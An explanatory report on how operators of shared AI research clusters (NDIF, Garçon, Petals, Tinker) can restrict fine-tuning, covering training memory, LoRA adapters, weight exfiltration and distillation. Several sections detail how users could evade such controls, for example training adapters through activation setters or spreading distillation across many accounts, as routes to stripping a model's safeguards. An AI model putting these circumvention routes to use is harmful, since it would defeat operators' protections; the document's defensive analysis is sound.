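# Technical controls against fine-tuning on shared AI research clusters

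## What fine-tuning needs from a shared cluster

A shared AI research cluster is a group of machines on which an operator keeps large trained models loaded for many researchers to use at once. Some researchers only want inference, which means giving the model an input and reading its output. Others do interpretability research, which means studying what the model computes between input and output. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It either changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes) or trains a small addition to them. An operator may want to allow inference and interpretability research but not fine-tuning. It can do this by banning weight updates, checking the jobs that users submit, and limiting how much data may leave the cluster.

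*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the terms for this kind of arrangement. It proposes that developers let people use a model, usually over a network, instead of giving them copies, and it sorts the necessary restrictions into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it. Without them, in Shevlane's example, a user could retrain a model until it learns a capability that the developer had deliberately left out.

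He preferred hosting models to distributing them because users of a hosted model have no local copy to modify. But he still wanted hosts to allow some modification. He imagined developers vetting proposed fine-tuning, and also running analysis tools uploaded by outside researchers and returning only the results. He left open how detailed that analysis could be, such as whether it could examine single neurons or only whole layers, before it revealed enough to recreate the model. An operator who lets researchers read any internal value allows the most detailed analysis, and so has to protect the model in some other way.

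### One training step

Many researchers write training code in PyTorch, an open-source library. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, an introductory tutorial, contains a complete training loop, and one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Forward pass. The model processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. On the way it computes activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next.
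2. Loss. The program compares the predictions with the right answers and reduces the difference to a single number.
3. Backward pass. The program works back from the loss and computes a gradient for each weight: the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. PyTorch deposits each gradient in a field beside its weight.
4. Optimiser. A rule turns the gradients into new values. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 should become 0.498.
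5. Write. The new value replaces the old one in memory.

PyTorch does the last two steps in a single call, so it is easy to miss that they are separate operations. Inference stops after the forward pass. Most interpretability work stops there too, or after a backward pass that uses some score of interest instead of the loss. The model is unchanged through the end of the backward pass.

The tutorial's program contains both kinds of job. Its training loop feeds 60,000 small pictures of clothing through a classifier in batches of 64 and updates the weights after each batch, or 938 times per pass over the data. Accuracy on separate test pictures rises from 43.1 percent after one pass to 70.3 percent after ten. The test loop runs the same classifier with gradients switched off and doesn't change any weights.

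### Gradients without updates

Banning the backward pass to prevent training would also block a lot of legitimate research. Some of this research builds on activation patching, a standard way of finding out which part of a model is responsible for some behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, inserts one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output score changes. If M is the score, a the original activation and δ the difference between the two activations, the effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for large models, so researchers can use gradients from a backward pass to approximate the effects of all components at once.

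Attribution patching is a substitute that takes less compute. It multiplies the gradient of M with respect to the activation by δ to estimate the same effect for all components at once. According to *RelP* (2025), a paper on a related method, the whole procedure needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses no optimiser and takes the gradient with respect to activations, so it never has to compute new weight values.

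Such work can use the backward pass heavily. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the main error in attribution patching to non-linear behaviour in the layers after the patched component. Their correction takes one more backward pass, and a more accurate version repeats the calculation at several points between a and a + δ. They estimated that integrated gradients, an older method that also averages over many such points, takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters. (A GPU is the processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI work.) A monitor that flagged long jobs full of backward passes would flag that study, even though it changed no model weights.

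In PyTorch, computing gradients and updating weights are separate operations. *Autograd mechanics* explains that each stored array of numbers carries a flag for whether it requires gradients, and the backward pass accumulates gradients only for those that do. An operator can freeze the weights by switching this flag off for all of them, and users can still ask for gradients of activations. But the flag is not a security control, because code with full access to the model can switch it back on. The documentation also recommends that people who write optimisers turn gradient recording off during the update, since they don't want to differentiate the update itself. Disabling gradients would therefore block attribution patching but would not stop code from writing to the weights. The remedy is to keep the weights where user code cannot alter them and to compare them periodically with a known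 good copy.

Two smaller complications involve batch normalisation and gradient accumulation. Batch normalisation layers keep running statistics, which even a forward pass changes in training mode. This rarely matters for large language models, which mostly use other kinds of normalisation that keep no such statistics. Gradient accumulation does matter under co-tenancy, where several users run work on the same loaded copy of a model. PyTorch adds gradients together by default, and its documentation warns that two backward passes running at once on shared parameters may both try to add to the same gradient field. One researcher's gradients could then end up in another's results even without a weight update. A separate function that returns gradients to the caller, instead of storing them beside the weights, avoids this problem.

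*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a shared research service, lists modifying parameters and training supplementary models among the things interpretability researchers do, along with inspecting activations and collecting gradients. A ban on parameter updates therefore prevents some interpretability research even when it works perfectly.

### What training costs in memory

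Full fine-tuning does leave one conspicuous sign, which is how much memory it takes. The usual accounting comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, who itemised the requirements of Adam, one of the most popular optimisers. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (momentum) and one of its square (variance). In the common mixed-precision set-up the model computes with 16-bit numbers while the optimiser keeps its own records in 32 bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters the sum looks like this:

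| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Momentum | 4 | 280 GB |
| Variance | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference needs only the memory in the first row, 140 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs. Training needs about 1.1 TB, which takes fourteen of the same GPUs. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same 16 bytes per parameter, grouped slightly differently.

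Fine-tuning also needs memory for activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass that the backward pass uses. The amount depends on the length and number of the inputs. For a model of 100 billion parameters and a batch of 32, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate around 60 GB, even with a technique that discards most activations and recomputes them later. Gradient-based interpretability also needs memory for activations, but it can do without the optimiser's records, which take up three quarters of the memory in the table.

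An operator could therefore guess what a job is doing from its memory use, but only roughly. *ZeRO* was designed to split the training state across machines, and over 64 GPUs the 1,120 GB comes to 17.5 GB each, which looks unremarkable on any single GPU. Other systems move part of the state to ordinary CPU memory, which slows training. The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is also a convention for one set-up, not a minimum. Plain gradient descent that keeps only 16-bit weights and gradients would need 4 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, the convention gives 2.8 TB, but Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported in *LoRA* that they trained it in 1.2 TB, about 7 bytes per parameter.

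### Adapters

The larger difficulty for anyone watching memory is the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in that same paper. An adapter is a small set of trained values added to a frozen model, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common form. The method leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but BA takes far fewer numbers to specify. GPT-3 has matrices with 12,288 rows and columns, about 151 million entries each. At r = 4, A and B together have 98,304 entries. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. The training step runs as usual, except that the optimiser updates only A and B.

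Hu and colleagues hypothesised that so few numbers are enough because the change in a model as it adapts to a task has a low "intrinsic rank". In their experiments, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried, including GPT-3, and a rank of one or two was sometimes sufficient.

For GPT-3, adapter training reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the weights at two bytes each. The optimiser's records take up almost no memory because very few parameters are being trained. On the 70-billion-parameter model, adapter training therefore needs a little over 140 GB plus activations, the same as a gradient-based interpretability job, so memory use no longer distinguishes the two.

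There are two ways to run the result. One is to merge it, which means computing W + BA once and storing that in place of W. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, describes this as normal practice at inference, since the merged model needs no extra computation. Merging updates the weights, so a ban on writes would catch it. The other way is to leave W alone and add the correction to the layer's output, since W′x = Wx + BAx for any input x. This never writes to the hosted weights, in training or in use. It only adds something to an activation, as a great deal of interpretability research does. A host that protects only the weights and lets users edit activations freely wrongly assumes that fine-tuning always involves a write to the model. The operator needs a separate control for adapters, such as an allowlist (a list of permitted operations, with everything else refused) that leaves out optimisers,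 or a rule that no trained values persist from one request to the next.

### Four routes to a tuned model

Someone who wants a tuned version of a hosted model can update the hosted weights, train an adapter on the host, copy the weights out and train them elsewhere, or train another model on the hosted model's outputs. These methods need very different things from the cluster, so different controls apply to them. An egress cap, in the table below, limits how much data may leave a protected system per job, per user or per unit of time.

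| Route | What it takes from the host | Controls that address it | Controls that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the hosted weights | Write access to the loaded model, and usually a great deal of memory | Bans on weight updates; job checks | Egress caps, as long as the tuned model stays on the host |
| Train an adapter on the host | Gradients, and a place to keep a few small matrices | Job checks; allowlists; limits on what users may store | Bans that cover only the hosted weights; egress caps sized to the weights |
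| Take the weights out and train elsewhere | A transfer of about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model | Egress caps; keeping user code away from the weights | Bans on weight updates |
| Train another model on the outputs | Ordinary answers, in bulk | Query quotas; account checks; usage monitoring | Bans on weight updates; egress caps sized to the weights |

Updating the hosted weights is the easiest form of fine-tuning to detect, because comparing the model with a stored copy will show the change. Training an adapter leaves the base model unchanged and produces a tiny file, about 35 MB in one of Hu's GPT-3 configurations, against 350 GB for the model. Read-only weights and an egress cap tight enough to keep the weights from leaving can therefore both work as designed while a user trains and downloads an adapter, so the job check has to prevent this. However, the adapter is of little use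 without the base model, so if the weights are secret, the user still depends on the host to run it.

A user who exfiltrates the weights, or removes them without permission, can fine-tune them on other machines, so restricting gradients in the user's cluster jobs would not prevent the training. Because the weights are large, limiting outbound transfers gives defenders time to notice. A cap of 1 GB a day would stretch a 140 GB transfer over 140 days.

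That advantage disappears when the data leaving is text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or what Shevlane called model stealing when it is done against the owner's wishes. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of taking "billions of tokens" from American models over millions of exchanges (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). A token is a word or part of one and averages about four characters in English, so a billion tokens of plain text is roughly 4 GB. Ten billion would be 40 GB, well under the 140 GB that a cap must block to stop a mid-sized model's weights from leaving.

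The traffic can also be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. These figures come from the accuser, which itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but they are good enough to indicate the size of the problem. A per-user limit low enough for 700 exchanges to exceed it would get in the way of ordinary research.

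Shevlane suggested a quota on queries, and companies have since added other checks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes classifiers, investigations into coordinated accounts, and a particular effort to hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to recover that reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop is impressive if outsiders can reproduce it. A research cluster can't hide the model's reasoning as easily, because it exists to show users what goes on inside the model.

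Distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the original model changes under fine-tuning, but it may be enough for someone who only wants the abilities without the restrictions. Controls on weights or weight updates don't prevent distillation.

### What the operator wants to protect

How much this matters depends on why the operator objects to fine-tuning. There are at least four possible reasons, and an operator who announces only "no fine-tuning" may not have decided between them.

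One reason to restrict fine-tuning is to protect other users' experiments. If several people share a loaded copy of a model and one of them changes its weights, everyone else ends up studying a different model. Banning writes to the shared copy is enough to prevent this. Private adapters don't affect other users, and Hu and colleagues point out that a server can leave adapters unmerged and pick a different one for each input in a batch. An operator with only this concern could therefore permit quite a lot of fine-tuning.

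Another reason to ban updates is to save compute. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite sharing costs across many users as a main reason for co-tenancy, and a few long training runs could use up the compute that other users hoped to share. But a ban serves this purpose poorly, because it would block a short adapter run and allow the 25 GPU-days of integrated gradients. A quota on GPU time limits compute use directly, whatever the job is for.

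Shevlane's reason was to keep safeguards intact, which is the most demanding aim because all four routes can lead to a model without them. An update or an adapter can remove the hosted model's refusals, a stolen copy can be retrained in any way, and, as OpenAI stresses, a distilled model can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. An operator with this aim needs job checks, egress caps and some monitoring of bulk querying, and will probably want to know who the users are.

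Egress caps and restricted access to the weights keep them secret. Banning fine-tuning on the host adds nothing to this protection, because a user could train adapters there without learning the weights.

Many research clusters host models whose weights anyone may download, so keeping the weights secret often serves no purpose. On those clusters, the ban on fine-tuning still keeps the shared copy unchanged and the GPUs free for other work. It cannot preserve the model's safeguards, because a user can download the same weights and fine-tune them on other machines, where the cluster's logs won't record it. The ban does deny that user the cluster's hardware, which is a real obstacle for the largest open models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so full training at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 6.5 TB of memory, and even LoRA takes more than 810 GB. A user with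 enough money can get around this by renting GPUs.

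## How the National Deep Inference Fabric keeps experiments from changing the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that keeps large models loaded on a cluster and lets many people run experiments inside the same copy. A team at Northeastern University built it with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and most of its computing power comes from DeltaAI at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. According to NDIF's *Get Started* page, the service is free for researchers and hosts large open-weight models, which people can also download. Researchers reach it through NNsight, an open-source library from the same team that extends PyTorch. The team also publishes the server's code, so other institutions can run their own NDIF.

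Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because few researchers can run the largest open models themselves. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and looked up the MMLU score of the largest model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent still studied models that score below 40 percent. Llama 3.1 405B, which early NDIF users tried in a pilot programme, needs about 810 GB of memory to load at two bytes per weight. NDIF's protections keep one user's experiment from interfering with other users' experiments, but they mostly don't prevent fine-tuning, which the team did not set out to stop.

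### How an experiment reaches the model

A researcher starts with a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and shapes of the layers but none of the weights, so it fits on a laptop. She writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. In the design the paper describes, NNsight records the operations in the block without running them. It can also check the shapes of the arrays, which catches many mistakes before anything leaves the laptop. When the block ends, NNsight sends the recorded experiment to NDIF. The server puts it in a queue, runs it together with the model's own computation, and returns the values the researcher marked for saving.

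The paper's running example uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The last step of layer 16's feed-forward block takes in 14,336 values, which interpretability researchers call neurons. The code sets three of them (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the prompt's final token and saves the model's output. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

NNsight represents this experiment as an intervention graph. The model already has a computation graph, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write as C = (V, A, E). The variable nodes V hold values, the apply nodes A perform operations, and the edges E connect each value to the operations that use it and each operation to the value it produces. In NNsight an apply node is a PyTorch module, such as one layer. The experiment is a second and much smaller graph, with nodes V′ and A′ of its own, and two kinds of edge join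 it to the model:

- A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment. Formally it runs from a node in V to a node in A′.
- A setter carries a value from the experiment back into the model, from a node in V′ to a node in A.

In the example, a getter fetches the 14,336 neurons. The experiment's nodes select three and set their values to 10, and a setter passes the altered values to the next step of the model. Another getter fetches the final output. The server runs the two graphs as one, which the paper calls interleaving. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit to layer 16 cannot depend on something the model computes from layer 16's output.

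This arrangement protects other users because a setter replaces a value in one run only, and the next request starts from the original graph. A layer's weights also sit inside its apply node, while getters and setters read and replace the node's inputs and outputs, so someone who uses only getters and setters never handles the weights.

But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted NNsight to express anything a researcher could write in PyTorch on a local machine, and they say it can express weight updates and training loops. The graph format therefore doesn't rule out weight updates, so the server has to make sure that any update is applied where it can't change the shared model's weights.

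### What the server protects

In a 2025 version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe three protections. Interleaving keeps each user's edits temporary. Users work with a copy of the model's parameters and cannot access the originals directly. Users can only reach models whose providers have authorised them.

They don't explain how much the server copies. Each full copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take another 810 GB, and making one for every user would defeat the purpose of sharing, so the server presumably copies only the parts that an experiment accesses. Either way, a user can change her copy without changing the shared original.

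The authorisation rule works through Hugging Face, the site that distributes the models. A researcher needs the meta version to write a request, and Hugging Face gives it only to people the model's provider has approved. This assumes that everyone who sends a request downloaded the meta version that way. To enforce the rule against a determined user, an operator would have the server check the user's approval.

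The three protections do not include an allowlist of operations, although the graph format suits one very well. A server could check each operation in a submitted graph against a list and refuse the graph if any were not on it, before running any of it. NNsight wraps 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations, few enough for a person to review. The list could leave out operations that write to stored parameters, open files or contact other machines.

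It would be much harder for such an allowlist to exclude training, because the simplest optimiser needs only multiplication and subtraction, which almost every experiment also needs. Omitting PyTorch's built-in optimisers inconveniences a user who wants to train something, but the user can still build an optimiser from the permitted operations.

Copied parameters would be a problem for a model with secret weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the system for proprietary models and say it is technically feasible to keep the parameters secret. A company would at least have to stop users from saving copied parameters and limit how many raw activations leave the server, because enough pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear layer determine the layer's weights. NDIF's open models don't have this problem because their weights are public.

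### Changing a layer without writing to it

Suppose that an operator gets all of this right and no user can write to the shared weights. A user can still run a model that behaves exactly as if the weights were different. To make a layer with weights W behave as though they were W + BA, where A and B are the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, she can compute BAx separately and use a setter to add it to the layer's output:

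Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

A small example shows that adding BAx to a layer's output has the same effect as adding BA to its weights. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (2, 1), so Wx = (4, 10). Take the row A = (1, 0) and the column B = (0, 0.5). Then Ax = 2 and BAx = (0, 1), so the setter adds (0, 1) to Wx and passes on (4, 11). Someone with write access could instead have added BA to W, which changes the 3 to 3.5. Multiplying the new matrix by x also gives (4, 11).

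The equation holds for every x, so if the user applies the correction at every position on every run, all later layers receive the same inputs as they would in the altered model, and the final output matches that model's apart from rounding. The weights in memory never change, so an operator who compares them with a stored copy will find no difference.

The three-neuron experiment is already a change of this kind. Fixing three inputs of a linear layer at 10 has the same effect as deleting three columns of its weight matrix and adding a constant to its output. In the paper's example, the change applies at one token of one prompt, so nobody would call it fine-tuning. But the mechanism would be the same if the change applied everywhere. A server that checks one setter at a time has no good way to tell a small experiment from one piece of a modified model.

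The low rank keeps the correction small enough to send with a request. The weight matrix in the example has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 58.7 million entries. At rank 4, A and B together have 73,728 entries, or about 147 kB at two bytes each.

### Learning without writing

Running a changed layer is only useful to someone who knows which change to make, and finding it takes training. Interpretability services happen to provide what this training requires. Let y = Wx + BAx be the corrected output, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. For a single input, the chain rule gives

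gradient for B = g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = Bᵀg xᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row, or a matrix on its side. Everything on the right is either the user's own (A and B) or an ordinary object of study (the activation x and the gradient g). The server needs the whole model to compute g, but neither formula involves writing to W. NNsight's own introduction shows users how to read a layer's output and take the gradient with respect to it in a few lines, because attribution methods depend on exactly that.

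Users who cannot write to the shared weights can therefore still train parameters of their own. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF's rules let a user create small tensors (arrays of numbers), improve them using the model's gradients, and feed the result back through a setter. They consider this normal research. Their paper cites earlier work that tuned prompts, trained small replacement modules or fitted dictionaries of features to a model's activations, all of which trained supplementary parameters while the model itself stayed frozen.

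This kind of learning does not harm other people's experiments, but it is a serious problem for an operator who wants to keep a hosted model's safeguards in place.

### Rules that would narrow the gap

A host could add rules to make training harder. Each of them takes something away from researchers who aren't fine-tuning anything.

The mildest restriction is to keep no optimiser state between requests. The server would delete everything a request created as soon as it finished, so a long training run could not resume from state stored on the server. This would affect few researchers, since most experiments finish in one request. But a user could easily get around it by saving the state locally and uploading it with the next request. Adam's two running averages for 73,728 trained values take up only about 590 kB at 32 bits each. To prevent such uploads, the server would have to refuse numerical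 arrays from users, which would also block steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour), probes (small classifiers that read activations) and feature dictionaries.

Time limits are easier to enforce, since a server can stop a job without analyzing what it does. They would block long training runs but not short ones. They would also block slow but legitimate methods such as integrated gradients, which repeats the gradient calculation at many points. A limit on each request would need to be combined with a limit on each user, or people will split the work across requests. Even then, the operator is only restricting compute, and training a small adapter may take less of it than a thorough attribution study.

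A host could also refuse to return or store trained adapters, but it would have difficulty recognising them. The rank-4 adapter above has 73,728 numbers, exactly as many as 18 of the 4,096-number activation vectors that Llama 3.1 8B passes between its layers. A researcher who saves one layer's activations for a single long sentence saves more data than that. The server could track which values came out of a training loop, but only if the loop ran on the server. If the user downloads x and g and does the arithmetic herself, the adapter isn't on the server until she sends it in. Refusing all trained values would also deprive researchers of their probes and dictionaries, which are often the whole result of a study.

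A stricter host could replace user-written experiments with a fixed menu. Users would supply prompts and choose layers, the server would run its own code for methods such as attribution patching, and users would get back only scores. This would do far more than the other rules to prevent training, because users could neither insert tensors nor collect raw gradients. It resembles Shevlane's idea of running outsiders' analysis tools and returning the results, except that outsiders could no longer write the tools. But it would remove most of the reason for having NDIF, because people who develop new interpretability methods need to run experiments that no fixed menu would include. They would have to go back to models that fit on their own hardware.

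This last tradeoff looks bad for a service that hosts open-weight models, since the same user can download the weights and train them elsewhere. It might make sense for a company that wants outside researchers to examine a secret model.

### Garçon and Petals

Garçon, an older internal research system at Anthropic, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model that runs on a remote cluster, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. That code can do anything to the weights, so sharing a loaded model would be unsafe, and each user gets a separate copy. This simple approach works because a researcher who damages the weights damages only her own copy, but it uses more memory. Ten people studying a 70-billion-parameter model need about 1.4 TB for the weights, while a single shared copy needs 140 GB.

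Petals takes the opposite approach and keeps user code off the shared machines. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, in a BitTorrent-like swarm. A researcher who wants to intervene at some layer receives the activations on her own computer, alters them, and sends them back for the remaining layers. The volunteers' machines never run her code, so it cannot change their weights. It can still add a LoRA adapter's output, BAx, to the activations. The designers of Petals evidently accepted this, since the title of their 2023 paper includes "collaborative inference and fine-tuning of large models".

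| | NDIF, as the paper describes it | Garçon | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user's code runs | On the server, as a graph | On the cluster, as arbitrary code | On the user's machine |
| Who shares a loaded model | Many users | Nobody | Many users |
| What protects other users | Temporary edits and copied parameters | A separate model for each user | Servers that run no user code |
| Main cost | The server must control what each request can do | A full set of weights in memory per user | Activations cross the network, often several times per run |

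Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of Petals and NDIF. They installed private versions of both on a server with one GPU and connected to it over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast for plain inference. NDIF was significantly faster for activation patching, because Petals had to send activations to the client and back, while NDIF did the patching on the server and returned only the final measurements.

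They also compared NDIF with the usual practice on academic clusters, where a researcher reserves a machine and loads the model herself. They used a batch of 32 examples and models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF avoided that wait because it had already loaded the models, though the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

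The developers ran these tests themselves. The tests don't measure queue times on a busy public service, and a private Petals server on a fast connection offers easier conditions than a swarm of volunteers' computers. Still, the difference is easy to explain. The safest design keeps user code away from the weights, so it has the real drawback of having to move activations to wherever that code runs.

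### From graphs to Python code

The paper argues that users can safely share a model through NDIF because it runs intervention graphs rather than arbitrary code, as Garçon does. NNsight has since switched to sending code instead of graphs.

In January, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed NNsight to send a user's functions to the server as source code, starting with version 0.5.16. The library previously sent bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs internally, so the move from graphs to code had happened earlier. The reason for the change was compatibility. Bytecode differs between versions of Python, while source code lets a researcher with Python 3.10 use a server with Python 3.11. The same update lets users send their own local modules with a request.

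The system is still described in the same terms. NNsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, lets users write ordinary Python, which the library runs in step with the model's forward pass. NDIF's README for server version 0.1.3, from the same month, describes the server as running "user-submitted intervention code".

This makes checking harder. A graph lists every operation in advance, so a server can read all of it before running anything. A Python program can determine which function to call next while it runs, so scanning the source beforehand may miss something. The server has to check the code as it runs or confine it so that any forbidden operation fails.

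NDIF's developers rely on confinement and openly acknowledge its limits. The server runs trusted requests in the same process as the model and its weights. It runs each untrusted request in a fresh, separate process, but only if the operator has chosen the sandboxed configuration. The development set-up turns this configuration on, but the ready-made image and an ordinary installation from source do not. Authentication is also off by default, and without it the server treats a request as trusted unless the request includes an explicit instruction not to.

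These defaults are reasonable for a private server, which is what the developers intend them for, and the developers tell operators to set up authentication before anyone else can reach the machine. On a shared cluster, the defaults would be a mistake. Code in the model's own process can do whatever PyTorch can, including write to the weights, so co-tenancy would have the same weakness that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw in Garçon. Separate processes should prevent accidents, such as a buggy experiment overwriting a layer, but the developers call them "process separation, not a security boundary". An operator who expects deliberate attempts to change the weights needs something stronger, for instance weights in memory that the user's process cannot write to, with only activations passing between the two. This would be Petals' arrangement inside one data centre, where the connection is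 much faster.

The README doesn't mention a list of permitted operations or state which configuration the public service uses. The contents page of NDIF's technical guide to NNsight lists a section called "Python Module Whitelist" in the chapter on remote execution, which suggests that the server restricts the libraries remote code may use. A list of modules is a coarser control than a list of operations. It can block libraries that open network connections, but it has to allow PyTorch, which includes optimisers.

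Outsiders can check part of this. The server code is public, so anyone can read what each configuration does, although the code doesn't show which version or settings the public service is running. With an open-weight model, they can also download the same weights, run the same prompts locally, and compare the activations with those from NDIF, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. A lasting change to the shared weights would produce a larger difference, at least on prompts that the change affects. This test would not detect other users' private adapters, because they leave the shared copy alone. Only the operator could look for those, by keeping records of what users submit and retrieve.

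## Hosted training interfaces that allow weight updates but keep the weights

NDIF lets researchers write nearly any experiment and tries to protect the shared weights from it. Tinker, by contrast, lets users train models, but only through a short list of named calls to a server. The AI company Thinking Machines released it in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning open-weight language models, as InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported. According to the company's overview, *Tinker*, the user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the service does the heavy computation. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, on models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters.

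Because adapters don't change the base weights, many users can train on the same hardware at once. Moritz and Griggs (2025), who lead an open-source project that implements the same API as Tinker, suggested viewing this kind of training service as an inference system that also supports backward passes.

### The calls in order

The reference page for the training client, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, documents a separate call for each part of the training step:

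| Call | What the user sends | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| `create_lora_training_client` | The name of a base model and a rank, 32 by default | Sets up a new adapter |
| `forward` | Examples and a choice of loss | Runs the model and returns the loss |
| `forward_backward` | The same | Also computes gradients and adds them to any it already holds |
| `optim_step` | A learning rate and other settings | Uses the gradients to update the adapter, with Adam by default |
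| `save_state` and two other save calls | A name and, optionally, an expiry time | Stores the adapter |
| `sample` | A prompt | Generates text with the base model or a saved adapter |

Of the three save calls, one stores the adapter and the optimiser state so that training can resume, another stores only the adapter for sampling, and the third converts the adapter to a format that works outside Tinker. A sample listing in Thinking Machines' command-line guide, *tinker checkpoint*, shows a 102 MB file for sampling and a 306 MB file for resuming, both named "final". The threefold difference is consistent with storing Adam's two running averages alongside the adapter.

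### Refusing the optimiser

With an interface like this, an operator can block weight updates by setting permissions. Together AI's *API Reference*, which documents a server with similar calls, lists separate web routes for the forward pass, the combined forward and backward pass, and the optimiser step. A gateway in front of the server could let a user reach the first two but block the optimiser step. The operator wouldn't have to inspect code or infer a job's purpose from its memory use.

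This ban would be hard to get around. A new LoRA adapter has no effect on the model until the optimiser changes it, so a user who repeatedly requested gradients would always get them for the unmodified model. On NDIF, a user could compute the update on their own computer and send the result back through a setter, but none of the calls in the table accept a user's adapter.

The operator does have to watch the calls that load saved weights. Tinker users can load a checkpoint from another account if they have an access token for it, and Together AI's server can reload weights from a checkpoint when it ends a session. Baseten, which runs a training service with much the same calls, lets a run start from a model on Hugging Face. Refusing only the optimiser and save calls therefore doesn't stop a user from bringing in a model trained elsewhere. To prevent this, the operator can let users load only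 checkpoints it has approved.

Tinker's own roles instead separate sampling from training. Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* describes a role called Project Sampler, which can generate text from finished adapters but cannot train or view training runs. Project Members and Project Managers can train. No role can compute gradients without also being able to run the optimiser, so an operator who wanted that combination would have to build it. One way is to use SkyRL tx, an engine from Moritz and Griggs (2026) that provides Tinker's calls on an institution's own machines.

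Even the simpler ban on training takes some care to set up, because roles apply to individual projects and a user who has access by several paths gets the most permissive role. Every organisation has a Default project in which all members can train unless someone changes the setting, and ordinary members can create new projects, which they then manage. If an operator only makes a student a Project Sampler on one project, the student can still train in the Default project or in a project they create. To prevent this, the operator would have to make the Default project read-only or lower the role it grants, and let only administrators create projects.

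This tight interface is of little use for interpretability. It returns losses and token probabilities but no activations, so a researcher can't do attribution patching through it. An operator could add a call that returns activations and their gradients, and users still couldn't use it for ordinary adapter training. A user could compute the first update herself, but the second needs gradients from the model with the adapter in place. A correction after the last layer is an exception, because the user can compute everything downstream of it herself. Activation patching needs a call that writes activations, which would bring back the problem that NDIF has.

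### Where a custom loss runs

Researchers often invent their own loss functions, and Tinker lets them train with these without running their code on the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes the procedure. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability the model gave to each target token. The user's computer calculates the loss from these log-probabilities, then the gradient of the loss with respect to each of them. It sends those gradients back, one number per token, and the server runs a second forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradients for the adapter.

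The method works because of the chain rule. Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of token i, and let cᵢ be the gradient of the user's loss with respect to ℓᵢ. The server holds every cᵢ fixed and differentiates the sum of cᵢℓᵢ, which has the same gradient as the user's loss at the current weights. For example, if the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities and two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −2, the loss is 5 and the values of c are −2 and −4. The server's sum is (−2)(−1) + (−4)(−2) = 10, which differs from the loss, but a small change in the adapter changes both by the same amount. The extra forward pass raises the computation by half, and the call can take up to three times as long.

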